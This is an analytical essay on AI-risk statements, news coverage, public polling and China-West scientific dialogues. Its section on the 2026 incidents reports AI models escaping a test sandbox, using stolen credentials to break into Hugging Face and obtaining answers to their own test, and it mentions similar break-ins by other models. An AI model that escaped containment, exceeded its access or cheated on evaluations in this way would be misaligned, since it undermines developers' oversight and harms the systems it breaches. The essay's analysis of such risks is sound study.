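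One study found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage centred more on experts and political leaders, and writers associated AI more closely with danger. Expert statements may have shaped this coverage, but a comparison centred on ChatGPT's launch can't separate their effect from that of other events. Those six months included ChatGPT's spread to millions of users, the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, and ended just as the extinction statement came out.

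Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared news outlets in two 2025 papers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found that priorities differed between six countries, including the US, the UK and India. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also emphasised different risks and described them in politicised language.

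Extinction ranked fifth out of six risks by how often outlets covered it, which suggests that it did not take over the news. The ranking doesn't account for how prominent the coverage was, though. A single front-page story about extinction might reach more people than 20 short items about biased software.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a statement. To do that, a researcher would at least need daily article counts from around the launch, corrected for other AI news and for reprints. Suppose that outlets publish 40 articles a day that mention human extinction from AI, and 100 a day in the week after a statement. The apparent effect is 60 articles a day. But if a company released a new model that same week and all AI coverage doubled, the researcher should have expected 80 articles a day without the statement, so the effect is at most 20. If 15 of those 20 are copies of a single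 wire story, the increase includes only six pieces of original reporting.

Even these six would mostly be reports of the statement itself, which mention extinction if the statement does. It would be more interesting to know whether articles that don't mention the statement still use its frame two months later. There seems to be no such study for any AI statement. PULSE counted coverage of the July launch, but its eight articles from eight sources leave out most of the reports in the table above. A search could also overcount by treating one CNN story, written by Hadas Gold, as five articles because it appeared on five stations' websites.

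### Rival statements in 2023

People who disagree with an expert statement often respond with their own, which gives reporters a dispute to cover. In the counterstatements of 2023, critics named different dangers of AI rather than simply denying that it was dangerous.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published a reply within days of the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute had cited their paper in the letter's first note, and they objected to the association. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They saw the real harms as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to document and disclose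 their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts people from these harms, a claim about public opinion that researchers can test.

In July 2023 the British Computer Society, a professional body for people who work in IT, published a letter with more than 1,300 signatures, over three times as many as the extinction statement had at its launch. Its signers called AI a "force for good" and denied that it was an existential threat. They worried that people might make bad decisions about how to develop and use it, and they wanted professional and technical standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. The number of signatures can't settle which view of the risk is right. It is also unsurprising that a professional body would recommend professional standards, or that AI companies would recommend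 rules they find acceptable.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released its joint statement on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met for the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The signers, who included Yann LeCun, accepted that openly available models can be misused, but thought it more dangerous to let a few companies control the most important models. They wrote that openness is "an antidote, not a poison" for safety. They expected outside researchers to find flaws that a company would miss or hide, and feared that hurried regulation would protect the largest companies from competition.

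Like the Mozilla signers, Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots colleagues feared concentrated power, but the two groups proposed different remedies. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run it, including people who would use it to produce the synthetic media that Gebru's group worried about.

### The openness letter of July 2026

By 2026 the argument for openness had more commercial support. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft led the effort behind *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July that 235 companies signed, including Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs,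 as a widely used and legitimate technique.

Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later. In it, Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones, and that people might use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just reached the frontier. Supporters of openness could cite it to argue that American companies needed open models to compete, and Amodei could cite it to argue that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

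Commercial interests are at least as visible here as in the staff statement. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a few laboratories serve everyone. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had pointed out that companies selling closed models benefit when officials scrutinise open ones.

Axios called the exchange a "manifesto war" and grouped the participants by the danger they feared. According to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Amodei and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* feared that capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. On 28 July, the day of the staff statement, Zuckerberg published a post arguing for broad access to powerful AI. Huxiu pointed out that Meta's chief scientist had signed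 the staff statement.

Calling the dispute a "war" in headlines hides how far the positions overlap. OpenAI signed the openness letter late and also endorsed the staff statement, after warning policymakers about open models the week before. This could be opportunism, as Altman's critics might suspect, but the two texts don't contradict each other. A government can allow open weights for today's models and still prepare to slow the training of much stronger ones. The two positions would conflict later if a slowdown had to cover open models that anyone could download and keep improving.

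### Were the 2026 incidents engineering failures?

LeCun sees the 2026 incidents as engineering failures. This rival framing should be answered with evidence.

Some of the evidence fits the view that the incidents were failures of containment. OpenAI's models escaped because the test environment had a flaw that nobody had noticed. The Standard reported that Altman responded by pausing testing while the company improved its "sandboxing", the isolation of code in a controlled environment. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its tests. More than 400 scientists also described the incidents largely as failures of containment in a letter that Riehl reported in October. They want an international body to standardise containment, record every failure and eventually publish the records.

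The October letter suggests that a problem described as an engineering failure can still be serious. Its signers expected that, without immediate changes, later incidents would be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure.

The main problem with LeCun's reading is that, according to Nolan, after finding the flaw the models used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and get the answers to the test they were taking. A better sandbox would have stopped the break-in, but it would not have removed whatever led the models to cheat. David Krueger told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI systems design their successors and hand over the controls unless the systems were clearly aligned. A sandbox doesn't do much to reduce that risk, because a system doing real research needs access to real computers.

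Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models during tests, so the problem was not limited to one company's sandbox, though both companies may have made the same engineering mistake. Evidence of how models behave when containment holds would be more informative. LeCun is mostly right if they stop trying to get out once the obvious flaws are fixed. But if stronger models keep searching for new ones, containment has to improve as fast as the models do, and engineers would have to block every attempt.

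### One person's warning

On 10 September 2026, Semafor published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The researcher was Paul Christiano, who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. He now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Christiano's warning is sharper than the wording that more than 1,000 employees signed in July. People who disagreed about the danger all had to accept the phrase "emerging risks", whereas Christiano spoke only for himself and could give a rough date. Readers also know whose opinion it is. A reporter who finds "meaningful risk" unclear can ask him what he meant, but can't usefully ask that of more than 1,000 signatories.

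But one person is easy to dismiss as an outlier, and Semafor's headline suggests that an individual warning is bigger news when other people back it. Although there was no statement to sign, the coverage again focused on famous names. The headline opens with the "top AI pioneers" and does not name Christiano, and the photograph is of Geoffrey Hinton.

The headline also differs from the quotation. The headline refers to "human extinction", while the quotation is about loss of control, which could be permanent without killing everyone. Christiano may well fear both. But a reader who saw only the headline would learn the worst possible outcome and miss "in the very near term", the phrase that would matter most to someone deciding what to do this year.

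## What statements do to public opinion

An expert statement might change public opinion in three ways. People may agree with it when a pollster shows it to them, come to think the danger is likely, or treat the danger as a political priority and vote or write to a legislator because of it. They can easily agree with the statement without thinking the danger is likely or making it a priority. Pollsters have measured the first two responses many times but the third much less often, although the third probably matters most to a minister.

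### Agreement with the extinction statement

Within days of the extinction statement's release in 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults and weighted their answers to match the population. Fifty-nine percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed.

The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent and the mean 26 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent said there was no chance. Someone who estimates 1 percent can consistently agree with the statement, since a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is a good reason to make something a priority. But this means majority support for the statement doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe. Most people also worried little about AI, with 68 percent saying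 they worried about its negative effects in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all.

Rethink Priorities had also asked about daily worry in April, so we can compare answers from before and after the statement. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24 percent. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of worrying more than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. So the statement and the other AI news of those weeks together changed daily worry very little. Many respondents had probably not heard of the statement yet.

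In its April poll, Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. AI was chosen by 4 percent, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war and 8 percent for a pandemic, the two other dangers named in the later statement. Climate change and asteroids also ranked above AI.

Agreement depends on whom pollsters ask. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Rethink Priorities had also found the most disagreement among the youngest adults.

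Mentioning a long list of signers may do little to raise public support. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov tested three wordings of a question about the pause letter, including one that mentioned more than 1,000 signers. Support for a pause was 58 to 61 percent in all three. A Rethink Priorities poll, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed, found 51 percent support. The gap may be due to the different samples rather than the mention of opponents, since one of YouGov's wordings also mentioned opposition and still got 60 percent.

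### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample for their reasons and sorted the answers of the 342 people who disagreed into themes. An answer could count under more than one.

- Other problems matter more: 36 percent
- AI will not cause extinction: 23.4 percent
- AI is not a threat yet: 21.6 percent
- People will stay in control of AI: 8.8 percent
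- AI brings benefits: 8.8 percent
- AI is not capable of such harm: 5 percent
- The fear comes from science fiction: 2.9 percent

Many of those with other priorities objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". They took it as a claim about the size of the risk, whereas Dan Hendrycks had meant it as an argument for early preparation. Climate change came up often. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43 percent versus 28 percent), which might help explain the Harvard undergraduates' views.

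The people who answered "not yet" seldom explained why a danger that is years away needs no attention now. One pointed out that Siri could not take dictation reliably. That objection is weaker now, and if others reasoned similarly, better AI may have changed more minds since 2023 than any statement did. However, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged, people often make up reasons for an opinion after forming it, so answering an objection might not persuade the person who raised it.

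### How many people think the danger is likely

Pollsters get very different answers depending on how they ask. In an April 2023 YouGov poll that set no deadline, 44 percent of Americans said AI was "very" or "somewhat" likely to cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities set deadlines that month, 9 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 percent within 50.

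The table below gives results from 2025 and 2026. The Yahoo figures come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The March 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which mainly presents the institute's own poll of 2,000 adults. The most recent figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, reported in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

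| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | YouGov | Concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race | 37% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that people will lose control of AI | 63% |
| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Superhuman AI should wait until proven safe and controllable, or never be developed | 64% |
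| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Wants an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Supports independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing "too fast" (not "about right" or "too slow") | 64% |
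| September 2026 | AP-NORC | "Extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control | About 80% |

These numbers don't form a trend, because almost every row is a different question. The wording probably mattered a great deal, since 37 percent of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race in March 2025 and 53 percent thought it likely seven months later. The institute's poll needs particular care because the institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and because few people would say that a company should build something before anyone has shown it to be safe. In September 2026, respondents to another poll wanted AI slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Many people may choose whichever cautious option the pollster offers.

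Similar questions from one pollster give the best comparisons. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. By March 2025 the figure was 37 percent, so the statements of 2023 do not seem to have produced a lasting rise. Concern has since risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

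Much of the recent polling took place in September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and more than 1,000 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked both companies, and Amodei's essay followed four days later. No poll can separate the effects of these events. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described its poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which establishes the order of events but not that the warnings changed opinion.

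*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the names with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which had "a sizable persuasive effect". This is weak evidence, because focus groups are small and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. But it fits YouGov's figures if liberals are more willing to believe the people who give the warnings.

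Most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, although reporters had mentioned it in nearly every story about the July statement. If news of an actual attack hadn't reached them, the statement probably hadn't either.

### Political priority

People can be quite sure that something is dangerous and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI as less important than several other problems, including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

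The AP-NORC poll can't show whether this has changed. Respondents said what the government should prioritise in its approach to AI, not how AI compares with other issues, and they could call every item very important. Protecting workers scored about as high as human control. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to base their vote on it. Ortutay and Sanders found that AI played a prominent role in major races before the midterm elections, but the issue was the data centres that companies want to build.

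Public opinion can still help people who want regulation, even when the issue is a low priority. Participants in the Engagious groups supported six specific policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A legislator who wants those policies may not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction first.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

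In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar complaint about the pause letter. They argue that attention is limited, so the time people spend worrying about extinction leaves less for biased software and exploited workers.

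Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

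Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised capability ratings for existential outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range.

If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate risks. The next table gives the effects on that concern, compared with the control group.

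| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Effect in points | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

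A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 3.5 false alarms (69 × 0.05) if none of the effects were real, so they adjusted the *p*-values upward.

Six of the seven effects are positive, meaning people became slightly more concerned about immediate risks, although only one of the six is statistically significant. The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and just missed significance. Distraction from immediate risks would produce a drop like this, but it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger, so chance is the most likely explanation.

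Every group in the third experiment also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely. Critics were evidently wrong to fear that a few frightening headlines would make ordinary readers forget about bias and job losses. Hoes made a more limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

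The experiments are less informative about limited attention, because a participant could give every risk a 10. But a newspaper editor has one front page, a foundation has a fixed sum to give away, and a legislature has only so many days in session. One risk could distract them from others even if no reader's opinion changed.

In late 2023 one analyst looked for signs of this in search data and grants, and found few. When Google searches about existential risk rose, searches for most critics and organisations concerned with present harms either did not change measurably or rose too. Copyright was an exception, as searches about it fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation rise in searches about existential risk. These estimates assume that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

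The funding figures are easier to interpret. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, soon after the two big statements, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Gebru's institute also got a larger annual grant. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so any loss might have appeared only later, and nobody knows whether the grants would have been even larger without the talk of extinction.

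Neither the experiments nor the 2023 figures show how legislators divide their attention, which was the main concern of many of the critics. Researchers could measure this by counting hearings or asking legislative staff how they spend their time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys of political elites are still rare compared with surveys of the public.

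### Which messages people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues also think campaigners talk too much about extinction, but their reason is that it doesn't work. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. They repeated this 15 times.

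If a message appears 3,000 times and people choose it as the best 600 times and the worst 900 times, a simple score would be (600 − 900) / 3,000 = −0.1. Messages about jobs had the highest average score and messages about children also did very well, while existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

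This method only ranks messages against each other. The ranking could be the same if the extinction messages all persuaded people a little, or if the messages about jobs persuaded nobody. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can also lower a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist, and the other two averaged about zero. People who say a message would make them sign a petition often don't sign one.

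The paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to mobilise the public, and the Seismic Foundation had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its earlier survey. This doesn't invalidate the ranking, but an independent team should repeat the test with messages written by people who believe in the extinction theme.

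Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023. This is some of the most direct evidence that an expert statement caught the public's attention, but the peak was low and short. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose in response to news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

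In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about ways to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article most increased both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk the top score of 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

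All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it slightly but not significantly more than the others, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work. So making people more afraid is not the only way to increase support for regulation. There was only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain any difference between them, and Johanna advised treating the results with caution.

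### The survey at a Harvard book event

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trippenbach and colleagues had used that title as an example of a message most people would dismiss. The event lasted about an hour, including questions and counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin. The audience answered the same survey questions before and after. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which pairs the before and after answers of 89 people.

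Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent.

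Almost all of this self-selected audience agreed with the statement before Soares spoke. Someone who attended reluctantly might have left more sceptical. About 180 people attended, but the matched results cover only half of them. If the other half didn't change their minds, the average rise for the whole room was only about 3 points. There was also no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

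### The gateway belief model

Statement organisers often hope that people will become concerned once they learn that experts are. The *gateway belief model*, a theory from research on climate change opinion, describes how this would work.

1. A message tells people how many experts agree.
2. They raise their estimate of expert agreement, which is the "gateway" belief.
3. They become more convinced that the problem is real, and more worried about it.
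4. They become more willing to support action.

The effect weakens at each step from perceived scientific agreement to personal belief to support for action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested the standard message on a sample of 10,527 people. The message corrected their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. But it strengthened beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and worry by about 0.05, and had no direct effect on support for public action. If support rose by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of belief, even the larger estimate would imply an increase in support of only 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 standard deviations, too small for politicians to notice.

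Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people judge scientific evidence, doubts that even these effects would survive outside the laboratory, where people hear competing messages and interpret them to suit the groups they belong to. The 27-country test partly addresses this doubt, because the message worked better on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists. It doesn't address his point about competing messages, which matters more for AI. Anyone who heard about the extinction statement in 2023 could soon read that 1,300 IT professionals had signed a letter against it.

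The model also depends on experts agreeing. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Accurately reporting what AI researchers think might even reduce public concern, because the median researcher in Katja Grace's 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5 percent, while the median American in the Rethink Priorities poll put the chance of extinction alone at 15 percent.

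Something like this may have happened in an experiment about aliens. Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, told 5,106 people how many experts believe that intelligent life exists elsewhere. Participants had overestimated the number, and their own belief fell slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations, after they learned the true figure.

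People's opinion of the experts matters too. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. That could lead people to ignore warnings from AI scientists, or to find them more believable because they already suspect these scientists of causing problems.

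There is some evidence that the last step of the model, from belief to support for action, holds for AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems. But this is a correlation, and people who already distrust technology companies might both see more risk and want more rules.

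Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of a message about expert agreement on AI risk. The closest study is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which presents two experiments with messages about scientists' agreement on AI's benefits. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, which made them more favourable and hopeful about AI, and this in turn made them more willing to support AI research. So the model's steps can work for AI, at least when the message is about benefits.

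A test on AI risk would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group the extinction statement with its signers and another group nothing, then ask both groups a month later to rank AI among other political issues. They would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on worry in the climate test. Rethink Priorities paid its respondents about $0.76 each for a four-minute survey in 2023. At that rate, surveying 12,600 people would cost less than $10,000 per round of questions, before the survey company's fees.

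## Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists in a Track II dialogue need to agree with people from a rival country and then get the result to a few officials, but they don't need to win over the public. The best-documented series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants have met five times since October 2023. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of other talks between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities.

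### How a Track II dialogue works

These dialogues need conveners whom both sides respect. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first IDAIS meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now runs the series and shares the hosting with other institutions. It takes no money from AI companies, which should spare it the kind of trouble that Cyrus Eaton's money caused the Pugwash scientists.

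Participants in these dialogues are mainly AI researchers and governance scholars, with some company executives and former officials. They take part as individuals, so their governments can disown anything they agree on. The organisers probably favour people who already take the danger seriously. If so, agreement among participants is weak evidence that Chinese and Western scientists as a whole agree.

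Organisers of such meetings often apply the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination took place under this rule in Shanghai in July 2025. Its hosts included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua institutes. The rule lets a professor try out an idea that their government dislikes, but it also keeps outsiders from learning who conceded what. IDAIS publishes its final texts and the signers' names, with only a few paragraphs about the discussions.

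The participants usually turn their discussions into a text that both sides can sign. Suppose they consider ten proposals, and the Western scientists accept seven and the Chinese scientists six. Then between three and six proposals are acceptable to both. An official who reads the final text can't tell whether one side rejected a missing proposal or nobody raised it.

Participants may present the text to officials in person, as they did in Beijing and Shanghai. Some also advise governments in their ordinary jobs. Two signers of the Shanghai statement work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Concordia AI considers important in China for safety evaluation, policy advice and standards. They could bring an idea to a ministry without mentioning the dialogue, which would make the dialogue's influence very hard to trace.

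### Oxford and Beijing

The first meeting almost certainly took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research group at Berkeley, gives this location, and CHAI and the foundation that runs Ditchley were both partners in the event. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the governments' AI safety summit, which began there the day after the scientists released their statement.

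Nineteen people signed the statement, four of them from institutions in mainland China. They agreed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Unlike the signers of the extinction statement five months earlier, they also asked for specific measures. They said governments should register models above a certain capability and require independent audits, and leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signers also wanted governments to define red lines, though they didn't name any, and to make operators immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

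They named five at the next meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The 24 listed signers included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and a head of research at ByteDance. Hinton may not have been in the room, since Concordia AI thinks his first visit to China was in 2025. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers proposed that no AI system should:

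- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

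Evaluators could check some of these red lines far more easily than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with power-seeking. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer, or a request for more computing power to do a harmless job, counts as seeking power. The post recommends describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using test cases to narrow the grey area between them.

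Events in 2026 have tested two of these lines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they seem to have shown the ability that the cyberattack line forbids, unless the damage they could do fell short of "serious financial losses". Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code is easier to defend under the first line because people approve the work, but that depends on what counts as approval. A manager who authorises a month of automated research in advance has approved it, though perhaps without understanding any particular step.

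The Beijing signers wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. They also wanted countries to base market access on whether a foreign government's AI rules met global standards, as judged by an international audit. This would give the standards some force, but the United States and China would have to accept an outside auditor's verdict on their own laws.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the third meeting in Venice in September 2024. The new signers included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. The scientists now asked how governments could enforce the red lines set in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

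- **Emergency preparedness.** National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and making contingency plans.
- **Safety assurance.** Before deploying a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to present a detailed argument that it is safe. Independent auditors would check the argument, and monitoring would continue after release.
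- **Independent research on safety and verification.** Governments and philanthropists would pay for techniques to check what developers, and perhaps eventually other states, claim about their AI systems.

The signers also proposed early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before a red line. If the red line is a model copying itself to another computer without help, the threshold might be completing most of the necessary steps in a test. Regulators who wait for a model to cross the red line may be too late to stop it.

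The version of the Venice statement that Gardels printed calls for funding for independent research to eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The archived copy of the official statement calls for "a significant fraction". Gardels probably printed an earlier draft. If so, somebody objected to the number, though the Oxford and Beijing signers had been willing to use it for a similar demand. There is no public record of who objected.

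The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception. The signers wrote that some of today's AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at control. Earlier statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. The signers asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The 32 signers included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun.

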